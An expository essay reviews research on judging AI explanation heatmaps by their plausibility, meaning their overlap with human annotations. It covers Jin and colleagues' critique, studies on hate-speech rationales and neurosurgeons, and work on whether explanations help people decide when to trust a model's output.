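
Scoring explanation methods by plausibility is common. Plausibility here means how closely a heatmap resembles what a person would have marked, not how believable a counterfactual is. The practice has some good arguments behind it, but several researchers think the scores measure the wrong thing. Developers who judge heatmaps this way may pass over a more useful one, just as a bank may if it chooses explanations by customer preference.

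### From an outline to a score

Plausibility scores come either from people's ratings or from software that compares each explanation with regions or words that annotators marked. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, by Weina Jin, Xiaoxiao Li and Ghassan Hamarneh, treats both kinds of score as estimates of how similar a machine explanation is to a human explanation of the same case.

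Suppose a radiologist outlines a tumour on a scan, and the outline covers 40 small squares. The software turns the heatmap into a region by keeping only its brightest squares, and someone has to decide how many to keep:

| Squares kept | Inside the outline | Intersection over union | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest 50 | 30 | 30/60 = 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Brightest 20 | 18 | 18/42 = 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

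Intersection over union is the area shared by the heatmap's highlighted region and the outline, divided by the total area the two cover together. Precision is the share of the highlighted region that lies inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that is highlighted. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. For texts, token F1 is calculated the same way, but counts words or parts of words instead of measuring area. The pointing game, a simpler measure, gives the share of images for which the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the outline.

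Both rows of the table describe the same heatmap. The broader region scores higher on intersection over union and F1, while the narrower one scores higher on precision. Some measures use the heatmap's full range of values instead of a single cut-off. An evaluator can calculate the correlation between these values and the importance people gave each feature, or check how well the values rank marked words above unmarked ones. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which covers every possible cut-off.

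The choice of measure can decide which model looks better. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to detect hate speech and compared each model's attention weights, which govern how it combines information from different words, with the words that annotators had marked. One version, which learned from the words that most annotators marked, scored 0.141 on a measure that counts an explanation as a match only if the intersection over union passes a threshold, such as one half, and 0.745 on AUPRC. Another version, which learned from every word that any annotator marked, scored 0.495 and 0.239 on the same measures, so the two measures of plausibility ranked the models in opposite orders. Overlap measures also give a model no credit if it relies on a synonym instead of the word an annotator marked.

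### How common the practice is

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched twelve major conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. About one in five evaluated the method with users. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few reasonable-looking examples that may have been hand-picked.

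Of the 312 papers, 181 included at least one quantitative evaluation. Jin and colleagues used the review to count how many of these 181 measured plausibility. They reported 68 (38%) in the June 2024 version of their paper and 62 (34%) in the May 2025 revision. In the revision, they added that more papers measured plausibility than any of the other eleven properties in the review.

Even the higher figure probably understates how much the field relies on plausibility, because papers that only show a few sensible-looking heatmaps leave readers to judge plausibility by eye.

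### Why researchers use it

People understand explanations that use features they already know. When a heatmap covers a tumour, a radiologist can check it within seconds, because doctors can describe what tumours look like and know how that appearance relates to the grade. If the heatmap covers apparently healthy tissue, the radiologist has no such knowledge to judge it by. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be intelligible to be useful, and that it must be plausible to be intelligible, because plausibility matters to how people make sense of things.

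Models that give good answers also tend to use good evidence. A model that grades tumours by using the tumour itself will probably still work at another hospital, whereas one that relies on a label in the corner of the scan may not. Researchers can therefore use accurate models to catch bad explanation methods. Suppose an accurate model relies on the tumour in 95% of scans. If one method highlights the tumour in 90% of scans and another in 30%, the second must be wrong about what the model relied on in at least 65% of scans.

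Scoring explanations against human ones also takes less work than running user studies. Once radiologists have outlined a set of tumours, researchers can score any number of new methods against the same outlines, whereas a user study means recruiting people again each time. Nauta and colleagues collect several complaints about user studies, including that other researchers can rarely replicate or compare the results. Another is that small changes to a method's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, too many for people to rate. Tests of faithfulness also take little work, but they can contradict one another, as they did for the refused loan applicant.

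### The reference describes a different decision

Jin and colleagues' main objection is that the annotators' marks are the wrong reference. An explanation method is meant to give the reasons for a model's output, so its explanations should be judged against the process by which the model reached that output. A radiologist's outline records how a radiologist would decide. It can match the model's process, but the radiologist drew it without examining the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) had already raised the same objection, that these scores compare explanations with prior knowledge that is independent of the model and so give no information about its inner mechanism.

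Software could therefore score well without running the model, by outlining the largest object in each picture. Nauta and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Adebayo and others found that heatmaps can look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture. A person who sees a bird's edges highlighted may think they are the reason the model labelled the picture "bird", although the same edges would be highlighted whatever the model had learned.

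Models learn from data that people labelled, so one could argue that human knowledge is indirectly a source of the model's reasons. Jin and colleagues answer that a model never captures everything in its training data or in the labellers' heads. If it did, it would make no mistakes. The explanation has to describe what the model did capture.

They also use a causal diagram to argue that plausibility cannot be even an indirect sign of faithfulness, because the two scores are independent of each other for any given explanation. This argument goes too far, because scores that are independent for any given explanation can still be correlated across different explanations. Two thermometers in a room can have independent errors at any given temperature, yet their readings rise and fall together as the temperature changes. Similarly, plausibility and faithfulness may well rise together across the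 many explanations researchers compare, if the model has learned to use the same features as people.

The difficulty is in knowing whether it has. In the argument about the model that relies on the tumour in 95% of scans, somebody had to know the 95% already, and the heatmaps were supposed to provide that information. Without it, a plausibility score mixes the quality of the model with the quality of the explanation method:

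| | Method reports the model accurately | Method misreports the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the tumour | Heatmap on the tumour | Heatmap elsewhere |
| Model relies on something else | Heatmap elsewhere | Heatmap may be on the tumour |

Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate these four possibilities with a pair of heatmaps, and conclude that someone who judges a heatmap by its appearance will be right in only one of the four. A heatmap that highlights the tumour may mean that everything is working or that two faults cancel out.

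This makes it hard to compare methods that researchers have tested on different models, since a poor method may score well because its model is good. Testing all the methods on one model removes that problem, but an inaccurate method can still score higher than an accurate one. If the model relies on the label in the corner for 20% of scans, an accurate method can highlight the tumour in at most 80% of them. A method that highlights the tumour every time will score higher, so the hospital will end up with the method that hides the model's reliance on the label.

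Most researchers who have written about this agree that plausibility and faithfulness need separate tests. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg warned against conflating the two and complained that most papers did not specify which one they were evaluating. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, gives much the same advice. Researchers still disagree about whether to score plausibility at all once faithfulness is tested separately.

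### Plausible explanations of wrong outputs

Jin and colleagues think that scoring explanations by how well they match human ones can do harm when the model is wrong. People expect good reasons to go with good conclusions, so a plausible explanation for a wrong output may mislead a doctor into accepting a wrong diagnosis or a judge into accepting a wrong recommendation.

They argue that plausible reasons for a wrong conclusion are always logically invalid, since a valid deductive argument with true premises cannot have a false conclusion. But medicine rarely works by deduction. Symptoms are evidence, and a careful doctor with good reasons will sometimes be wrong. A faithful explanation can also be misleading. If the model based its grade on the tumour but got the grade wrong, an accurate heatmap will still highlight the tumour. The heatmap shows which parts of the image the model used, but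 not how it got from them to the grade. Better explanation methods therefore can't eliminate every misleading explanation, at least while the explanation is only a heatmap.

The stronger argument concerns the choice between methods. Jin and colleagues imagine a model that is right 90% of the time, and several explanation methods that do about equally well on every criterion except plausibility. If the developers choose the most plausible method, doctors might accept the model's output in 5% more cases, or 50 more out of 1,000. The definition of plausibility doesn't tie it to correctness, so 5 of those 50 outputs would be wrong.

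The example counts only the harm from the 5 wrong outputs and leaves out the 45 right ones. Whether patients would be better off depends on how many of those 50 cases the doctors would have got right without the model. Accepting the model's outputs would help if they would have got 40 right, but do harm if they would have got 48 right. Either way, the explanations would not serve their main purpose, which is to help doctors tell wrong outputs from right ones.

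Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a peer reviewer or an opposition party, whose job is to find fault. Rewarding a reviewer for making every manuscript sound convincing would defeat the purpose of review. They accept that a plausible explanation makes people more willing to trust a single output, but deny that this leads to lasting trust in the system. They argue that people come to trust a system when they can predict how it will behave, including when it will fail.

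The same reasoning applies to developers looking for faults. If a model has learned to rely on a label in the corner of a scan, a useful explanation will highlight that label, even though this looks odd to a person. A developer who has chosen the method with the most natural-looking heatmaps is less likely to see such an explanation.

### Thirty-five neurosurgeons

Jin and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier clinical study to test whether plausible explanations make people more willing to accept an output. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans and decided whether the tumour was of high or low grade. For each scan, the doctor first graded the tumour without help, then saw the model's grade with a heatmap of the regions that had influenced it, and made a final decision. The doctor also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement.

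In the June 2024 version of the paper, the mean rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that disagreed. That makes 744 decisions, fewer than the 875 that 35 doctors reading 25 scans each would have made.

The gap is large and fits the theory's prediction. But Jin and colleagues admit that agreement is weak evidence that a doctor accepted the model's output. There were only two possible grades, so a doctor whose final decision matched the model's may have kept their first judgement. Only the disagreements clearly show a doctor rejecting the model's output. Jin and colleagues used the data because they knew of no other public dataset that recorded both plausibility ratings and a rough measure of people's trust in the outputs. They recommend that future studies ask doctors directly whether they accepted the model's suggestion.

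The data also fit other accounts. A doctor who already thought a tumour was high-grade may have rated the heatmap more generously when the model gave the same grade, in which case agreement raised the rating rather than the reverse. Or the model may have relied on the wrong part of the image and given the wrong grade, and the doctor may have noticed the odd heatmap and rightly rejected the output. The low rating would then have been a useful warning, which would count in favour of plausibility.

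A closer test would use only the scans on which doctors first disagreed with the model, and check whether they changed their minds more often when they found the heatmap plausible. Researchers would also need each tumour's true grade to tell good changes of mind from bad ones.

### Sixteen methods

The second analysis looked at explanation methods instead of doctors. Jin and colleagues used the results of their earlier comparison of 16 methods on medical images and found that the more plausible methods also produced more misleading explanations. They describe the correlation as high in the June 2024 version.

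Some correlation of this kind is almost bound to appear, because a misleading explanation is by definition a plausible one. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 cases right, and three methods explain all of its outputs:

| Method | Plausible explanations of the 90 right outputs | Plausible explanations of the 10 wrong outputs | All plausible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 81 | 9 | 90 |
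| C | 80 | 2 | 82 |

Method B produces more misleading explanations than A, but only because it makes all its explanations look more plausible. With either method, one in ten plausible explanations accompanies a wrong output. Method C's explanations look reasonable when the model is right and usually look wrong when the model is wrong, which is what a doctor needs. But a developer who ranked the three methods by average plausibility would still choose B.

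A high correlation across the 16 methods is therefore useful mainly as a sign that few, if any, of them behaved like C. It doesn't show that plausible explanations have to be misleading. In a related proposal, Jin and colleagues say developers should aim for explanations that are more plausible when the output is correct and less plausible when it is wrong.

In an earlier version of the paper, they acknowledge another limitation. Their analysis suggested that a method's plausibility on one model and task may not carry over to others. If so, a ranking of methods has little value, because people use such rankings to choose a method for a new model. They suspect that faithfulness may not carry over either, which would be a problem for their preferred test as well.

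In the May 2025 revision, Jin and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the same two sets of data. They rewrote the paper as a position paper, called the use of plausibility as a criterion unscientific and unethical, and called on the field to stop using it to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. The conceptual argument gives good reason not to choose methods by average plausibility. The data are less conclusive, since one analysis has only a rough measure of acceptance and the other finds a correlation that follows partly from the definitions. Neither tested whether doctors made better decisions with explanations from a less plausible method.

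### Bees, flies and flowers

The case for plausibility began with the claim that people need familiar features in order to understand an explanation. Jin and colleagues answer it with a model that tells pictures of bees from pictures of flies. They consider three explanations:

- A heatmap highlights an area in which the viewer can't identify any definite feature, so the viewer learns nothing from it.
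- A heatmap highlights the parts of the insect that a person would look at, and the viewer understands it at once.
- A heatmap highlights an area away from those parts, but a caption adds that the model is relying on flowers.

The last explanation overlaps with a person's marks as little as the first one does, so an overlap score would rate both very low. Yet the viewer can follow the last one, because bees visit flowers and a flower in the picture therefore suggests a bee. The viewer can also learn from it that the model will probably mistake a fly on a flower for a bee, which the natural-looking heatmap would not show.

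Jin and colleagues explain why the caption helps by dividing a person's reasoning into two steps. The viewer has to see which feature the explanation picks out, then work out how that feature leads to the output. Familiar features make both steps easy because the viewer has taken them many times before, but words can supply the same steps for an unfamiliar feature. Familiar features are therefore sufficient but not necessary for understanding, and developers who focus on raising overlap scores may neglect captions and other ways of making an explanation clearer.

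They add that a higher score may not mean better understanding, even when the features are familiar. A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 may not improve understanding at all, because most of the explanation would still be ambiguous.

This contradicts the claim in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that an explanation must be plausible before anyone can understand it, but only if plausibility means overlap with a person's marks. Someone who reads the caption about flowers may find it a reasonable account of what the model did, even though they would never identify a bee that way themselves. Their rating could be high or low depending on whether the question is "Is this how you would decide?" or "Does this make sense as the model's reason?" The neurosurgeons answered the first kind of question. Studies that ask only whether an explanation is "reasonable" leave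 participants to decide which of the two they are answering.

### Training, diagnosis and one criterion among many

Most of these objections don't apply to some uses of plausibility. For example, developers sometimes train a model to rely on the features that people consider important, hoping that it will be right for the right reasons. Jin and colleagues accept this as long as the model improves. They object to changing the explanation method so that it shows sensible features whether or not the model uses them. They count choosing a method by its plausibility score as a form of such change.

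In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Muscato and colleagues tested two existing ways of training on human marks. Masked rationale prediction first trains the model to predict which words people marked, and then trains it to classify posts. Supervised rational attention trains the model to do both at once, and directly penalises attention weights that differ from the marks. These are the results when the models learned from majority labels and majority marks:

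| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, masked prediction | 0.704 | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| English, supervised attention | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| Portuguese, masked prediction | 0.902 | 0.552 | 0.158 | 0.046 |
| Portuguese, supervised attention | 0.904 | 0.745 | 0.454 | −0.036 |

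Supervised attention produced much more plausible explanations in both languages but hardly affected accuracy. If the models learned better reasons, those reasons did not help them classify these posts, though they might help with other kinds of posts. Among the measures of faithfulness, sufficiency (measured here as a fall in the model's confidence) improved in both languages, while comprehensiveness improved a lot in Portuguese and got somewhat worse in English.

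These results do not show whether the models came to rely on the marked words or only to highlight them. The attention weights are part of the model and also its explanation, so a penalty on the weights changes both. Muscato and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

Plausibility also helps developers find faults in a model. An implausible explanation of a right answer can show that the model is relying on an accidental pattern in the data, as when the model that sorted dogs from fish had learned to associate people with dogs. The developer needs an explanation method that has already passed a test of faithfulness, since otherwise the odd explanation may come from the method rather than the model. A low plausibility score is then a reason to investigate, but a high score does not mean that the model is sound.

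Jin and colleagues accept this use and cite studies of bias detection as examples. They describe plausibility as a means of evaluation, not an end, and the goal depends on what the user wants. A doctor checking outputs needs explanations that look sensible when the model is right and odd when it is wrong. A scientist hoping to learn something new from the model would be most interested in odd explanations of correct outputs, which would count as failures under a plausibility score.

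The most common defence is that plausibility is only one criterion among several. Dembinsky and colleagues use it as one of seven criteria, which also include fidelity, consistency and efficiency. Nauta and colleagues call it coherence, meaning agreement with background knowledge and general consensus, and list it separately from correctness among their twelve properties. Reporting plausibility and faithfulness separately prevents a plausible but unfaithful method from passing as a good one, provided readers look at both scores.

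However, a developer who has to pick one method must combine the scores. If the candidates are close on everything else, plausibility determines the choice, as in the example of the 90% accurate model. Nauta and colleagues also hope that developers will build measures of explanation quality into training, so that software optimises them automatically. This could be valuable for faithfulness, but software that optimises plausibility might just learn to draw what annotators draw.

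### Annotators who mark different words

People can justify the same label differently, so anyone who wants explanations to match human ones has to decide whose to use. Muscato and colleagues used two collections of posts in which annotators had marked the words that justified their labels. The English collection has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, each with three annotators, and the Portuguese one has about 7,000 Instagram comments on Brazilian politicians, each with two expert annotators. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, annotators' agreement on the marked words was 0.49 for the English posts and 0.62 for the Portuguese ones. Their agreement on the labels was 0.42 for the English posts and 0.75 for the Portuguese ones.

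Benchmarks usually deal with disagreement by keeping the words that a majority marked. Suppose three people explain why the review "slow service, rude waiter, cold soup" is negative, and each marks the two complaints they find most serious:

| Annotator | Words marked | Intersection over union with the majority's words | Intersection over union with each other annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | slow, rude | 0.67 | 0.33 |
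| Second | rude, cold | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Third | slow, cold | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Two people marked each of the three adjectives, so the reference contains all three, an explanation that nobody gave. If the benchmark had used only one annotator's answer as the reference, the other two answers would have failed to reach an overlap of one half with it, although neither is wrong. A model's explanation could also miss that threshold without being wrong.

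Muscato and colleagues propose keeping annotators' disagreement in the reference by weighting each word according to how many of them marked it, so all three adjectives in the review would get two thirds. They conclude that such graded references generally improve both classification and explanations, but their plausibility results are mixed. On the English posts, the best model trained on graded marks had a token F1 of 0.681, compared with 0.651 for supervised attention trained on majority marks. On the Portuguese comments, the majority version scored higher, at 0.745 against 0.655 for the corresponding graded version. The Portuguese annotators had agreed with one another more, which may have left less disagreement for a graded reference to capture. Grades from only two annotators are also coarse.

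People reasonably disagree about hate speech, and radiologists may well agree more about the edge of a tumour. But disagreement also arises outside offensive language. Dembinsky and colleagues cite studies in which people's ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and with their cultural background. A developer who reports that explanations match human ones at 0.65 should therefore also report how well the humans matched one another, since that score could be close to the best possible on one dataset and poor on another.

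A graded reference would record what people think more fairly, but it would still record their reasons rather than the model's. A model that relied on flowers to recognise bees would score badly against it, however many annotators took part.

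## Whether explanations help people decide when to trust a model

A doctor who grades tumours with a model's help can accept the model's answer or keep their own. If they accept most of its right answers and reject most of its wrong ones, the doctor and the model together can be more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Jin and colleagues argue in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* that choosing explanations for their plausibility can't produce complementary performance. They support this with two theorems that need only simple algebra.

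### The two theorems

Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *h* the doctor's accuracy when working alone, and *q* the share of the model's answers that the doctor accepts. The doctor uses their own answer for the rest. If acceptance has nothing to do with whether the model is right, and the doctor is as accurate on the remaining cases as on any others, joint accuracy is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*h*.

This is a weighted average of *a* and *h*, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If the model's accuracy is 0.8 and the doctor's is 0.7, accepting half of the model's answers gives 0.75, and accepting all of them gives 0.8. An explanation method that makes every heatmap look more convincing raises *q*, but it can at most bring the doctor up to the model's accuracy, which the hospital could get from the model alone.

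The second theorem allows acceptance to depend on whether the model is right. Let *p*₁ be the share of right answers that the doctor accepts, and *p*₀ the share of wrong ones. Joint accuracy is then

*ap*₁ + *h*[*a*(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*₀)].

The first term covers the right answers that the doctor accepts. The square brackets contain all the answers that the doctor rejects and replaces with their own. If the doctor accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, joint accuracy is 0.72 + 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.12) = 0.86. If they accept 90% of both, it is 0.72 + 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.79, slightly worse than the model alone.

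Rearranging the formula makes the trade-off easier to see:

*h* + *a*(1 − *h*)*p*₁ − (1 − *a*)*hp*₀.

Without the model, the doctor is right in 70% of cases. Accepting the model's answer helps when only the model is right, which happens in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of cases. It does harm when only the doctor is right, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of cases. It makes no difference when both are right or both are wrong.

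To do better than a model that is more accurate than they are, the doctor needs

*p*₁ > [*a* − *h* + (1 − *a*)*hp*₀] / [*a*(1 − *h*)].

Doctors need to accept the model's right answers more often than its wrong ones, but that alone is not enough. A doctor who accepts 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones reaches an accuracy of only 0.79, because they overrule the model too often when it is right. The table shows how the requirement changes with the model's accuracy, for a doctor who is right 70% of the time and accepts 40% of wrong answers.

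| Model's accuracy | Right answers the doctor must accept to beat the model | Joint accuracy if the doctor judged every answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | More than 40% | 91% |
| 80% | More than 65% | 94% |
| 90% | More than 84% | 97% |
| 95% | More than 93% | 98.5% |

A person and a model working together can most easily outperform either one alone when they are about equally accurate. If the model is much more accurate, the person has few errors to catch, and a doctor who overrules even a small share of the model's correct answers adds more errors than they fix.

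### When the theorems don't apply

Jin and colleagues ran simulations that agreed with both theorems. The simulated people accepted or rejected each answer according to its plausibility, as the theorems assume, so the simulations could not show whether real people behave this way.

This calculation assumes that the doctor is equally accurate whether the model is right or wrong, but both may struggle with the same scans. Suppose the doctor is right on 80% of the scans that the model gets right but on only 30% of those it gets wrong. The doctor's overall accuracy is still 70%, but accepting 90% of the model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones now gives a joint accuracy of 0.82 instead of 0.86. The doctor rejects as many of the model's wrong answers as before but replaces more of them with other wrong answers.

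People may also accept the model's answer mainly when they would have been wrong themselves. Suppose a doctor who can usually tell when they are out of their depth accepts the model's answer on 80% of the scans they would get wrong and 20% of those they would get right. If the doctor's errors are unrelated to the model's, the doctor accepts 38% of the model's right answers and 38% of its wrong ones. The first theorem would limit joint accuracy to 0.8, but it is actually 0.7 + 0.24 × 0.8 − 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.86. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that acceptance depends only on how plausible the explanation is. If the doctor's two acceptance rates were swapped, joint accuracy would be only 0.64, which is worse than the 0.7 the doctor achieves alone.

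People can also combine their own answer with the model's instead of choosing between them. If someone values a house at £300,000, the model says £340,000, and it sells for £320,000, the average is exactly right although both estimates were £20,000 out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) note in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that such gains in accuracy are well documented when researchers combine independent human and machine judgements statistically.

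Explanations can make people's judgements less independent of the model's. In a house-price experiment reported in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), SHAP attributions tended to pull people's estimates towards the model's. A version of SHAP designed to highlight information that complemented people's judgement did not. Moving towards a good model's estimate can make a person's estimate more accurate, but averaging the two then helps less because one partly copies the other.

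Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled only the simplest arrangement, and that a doctor might instead treat the model's answer as one of several possible diagnoses. The first theorem is still a good reason not to expect much from plausibility alone. It doesn't show that a team using plausible explanations can never outperform both its members, because people also have other information about when to defer.

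### Scoring plausibility against a target

Jin and colleagues propose scoring explanation methods by how closely the plausibility of their explanations tracks what the user is trying to find out, rather than by average plausibility. When a doctor is checking outputs, explanations should be more plausible for correct outputs than for incorrect ones. If a developer is looking for bias and the model relies on the biased feature, a good method's heatmaps should look wrong.

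They had already tested whether plausibility was related to correctness on the brain-tumour scans, using 16 explanation methods. They measured correctness by the probability that the model gave to the true grade, and its correlations with plausibility were low to moderate, at around 0.3 to 0.4. An earlier evaluation by the same researchers, on brain and knee scans, had found no significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong outputs. Both results can hold because the probability of the true grade also varies among the right outputs.

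Even a weak correlation could be useful. Suppose the doctor in the first example accepts 80% of the model's answers, and acceptance has a correlation of 0.35 with correctness. The doctor then accepts 87% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones, which gives a joint accuracy of 0.84. But this requires the doctor's decisions to correlate with correctness as strongly as the computed plausibility scores did. A doctor who sometimes ignored the heatmap, or judged it differently from the software, would probably benefit less.

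A model's stated confidence can also warn of a wrong answer, and it is quicker to read than an explanation. Jin and colleagues recognise this overlap and hope that explanations could also show where the uncertainty comes from. The proposed score doesn't measure whether they do. A method that drew a neat heatmap when the model was confident and a messy one when it wasn't could score well without identifying any feature the model used. This is one reason Jin and colleagues want methods to pass a faithfulness test first.

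Testing whether explanations reveal bias requires a model with a known fault. Researchers can train one on images in which an irrelevant mark appears with one of the labels, then check whether the explanations show that the model uses the mark. Jin and colleagues cite two studies of this kind, both with mixed results. Adebayo and others tested three forms of explanation on five image tasks, and the explanations revealed the false clue only some of the time. They also measured false alarms. Sun and others tested six methods on a model for detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and only two were highly sensitive to the false clue.

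### Explanations with and without feedback

Berger and colleagues reanalysed 74 studies of people making decisions with a model, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had collected for a 2024 meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that people working with a model did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that explanations did not change this. Together, people and models tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the model, and worse than the model alone when the model was more accurate.

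According to the new analysis, people in a typical study were unable to learn when to trust the model. They worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition in which people learned the correct answer after each case.

The table gives the average difference in performance between the team and its better member, in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). Zero means that they did equally well.

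| Conditions | Number of results | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is the negative one for explanations without feedback. The abstract says that explanations with feedback were associated with complementary performance, but that estimate is based on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. The gap between explanations with and without feedback is large, at 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the gap could also reflect other differences between the studies. The direction of the results did not change when Berger and colleagues accounted for 12 such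 differences, one at a time.

A value can be negative even when people became more accurate with explanations. The doctor who accepted 90% of all answers improved from 0.70 to 0.79 but still counts as a failure here, because the model alone scored 0.80. To measure what an explanation contributed, researchers have to compare people who saw it alongside the model's answer with people who saw only the answer.

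Feedback may also work without teaching people to read explanations, by simply showing them that the model is usually better than they are. In three studies with records of each decision, Berger and colleagues found that people gradually learned to follow a better-performing model when they had informative signals. This can raise a team's performance to the model's level, but to do better than the model, people need to recognise particular cases where it is wrong.

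People don't get good feedback on many real decisions. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues accept that slow or noisy feedback makes learning harder, so their result is more encouraging for work where outcomes are soon known.

### How much an explanation could add

An explanation may fail to improve people's decisions because it is bad, or because there was little room for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes working out how much an explanation could improve decisions before testing it on people.

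One analysis uses as its benchmark an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how every piece of evidence relates to the truth. An explanation is computed from the case and the model's output, so a decision-maker who already uses both perfectly would learn nothing more from it. Explanations can therefore help only because real people overlook or misuse the information they have. The maximum value of an explanation is the difference between the ideal decision-maker's score with the full case and their score with only the base rates.

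Suppose a biopsy scores 1 if it finds a disease and 0 if it doesn't, and doing no biopsy scores 0.5. If 30% of patients have the disease, a doctor who can't tell which patients are ill does best by never doing a biopsy, which averages 0.5. A doctor who always knew who was ill would average 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so an explanation can add at most 0.15 to the first doctor's average. Guo and colleagues estimated from hospital records and chest X-rays that the possible gain for a decision scored this way is about 0.12.

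A second limit takes account of what people already know. The researchers collect decisions from people who have no explanation, then calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker would do if given the full case instead of only those decisions. If the difference is small, a new explanation method is unlikely to help, however well it scores on other criteria.

Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they were bad at without help. These are the changes in accuracy when people also saw an explanation:

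| Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap over the words | +10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | +8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Heatmap over random words | +7 points | 3 to 10 |

The random heatmap helped people almost as much as the real one, even though it contained no true information about why the model had given its answer. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the content of the explanation. People may have followed the model more often when its answer came with highlighting. If the model is more accurate than the person, following it indiscriminately raises accuracy, which is consistent with the first theorem.

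In the other experiment, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation, including one written by experts, changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues estimate that nearly all of these explanations contained almost no information beyond what people had already used. They say their method would have predicted the failure, but they applied it after the results were known. The method still needs a test in which researchers publish the estimate before they have the results.

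They also tested the method on a known bias. They trained two language models, one of them on toxic comments, and used the models' internal features to explain which was which. Three features contained nearly everything an ideal auditor needed, but the actual auditor, a language model standing in for people, improved by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five. Human auditors might do better or worse.

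### Explanations that let people check the answer

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out that explanations had improved the joint accuracy of person and model only in studies where the model alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. They ran experiments with a model about as accurate as the participants, where it should be easiest for a team to outperform both its members. The teams did so, but they also did so when people saw only the model's answer and its confidence.

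*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer. In its maze example, a model predicts whether there is a way through and draws the path, which the person can check much faster than they could solve the maze. They accept the answer if the path is valid and solve the maze themselves if it crosses a wall, since there may still be another way through. The person and model together can then do better than either alone, even if the model is less accurate than the person.

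The same form of explanation can let people verify a model's answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. But if a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, people still can't verify the answer, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. A maze question can also be harder to check when the model has to identify the nearest of three exits. Fok and Weld expect that a path to one exit would help very little, while the shortest paths to all three would be enough.

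They list 29 results from earlier studies, covering tasks from loans to trivia:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | Not achieved |
| No | 3 | Achieved, but possibly not because of the explanation |
| Yes | 5 | Achieved |

The pattern is very clear, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, and only five allowed verification. Four of those five were for tasks that involved answering questions from text or general knowledge, and the fifth was for the maze task. Besides allowing verification, these tasks may differ from predicting loan defaults in other ways that make complementary performance easier.

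Fok and Weld see two obstacles to using most feature attributions to decide when to trust a model. An explanation can mislead people without making them suspicious, and a model can give a right answer for a bad reason, which may lead the person to reject it. Even if they don't reject it, they have to work out the answer themselves, so they save no time. In some tasks, nobody can verify the answer because it depends on future events. For example, highlighting parts of a loan application can't prove that the borrower will repay.

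Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. A valid path through a maze, for example, proves that the maze has a solution even if the model reached its answer in some other way. Jin and colleagues instead hold that every explanation should first pass a test of faithfulness. Fok and Weld's position fits someone who can check the answer, while Jin and colleagues' fits a developer who needs to know how the model reached its answer to judge whether it will work on other mazes.

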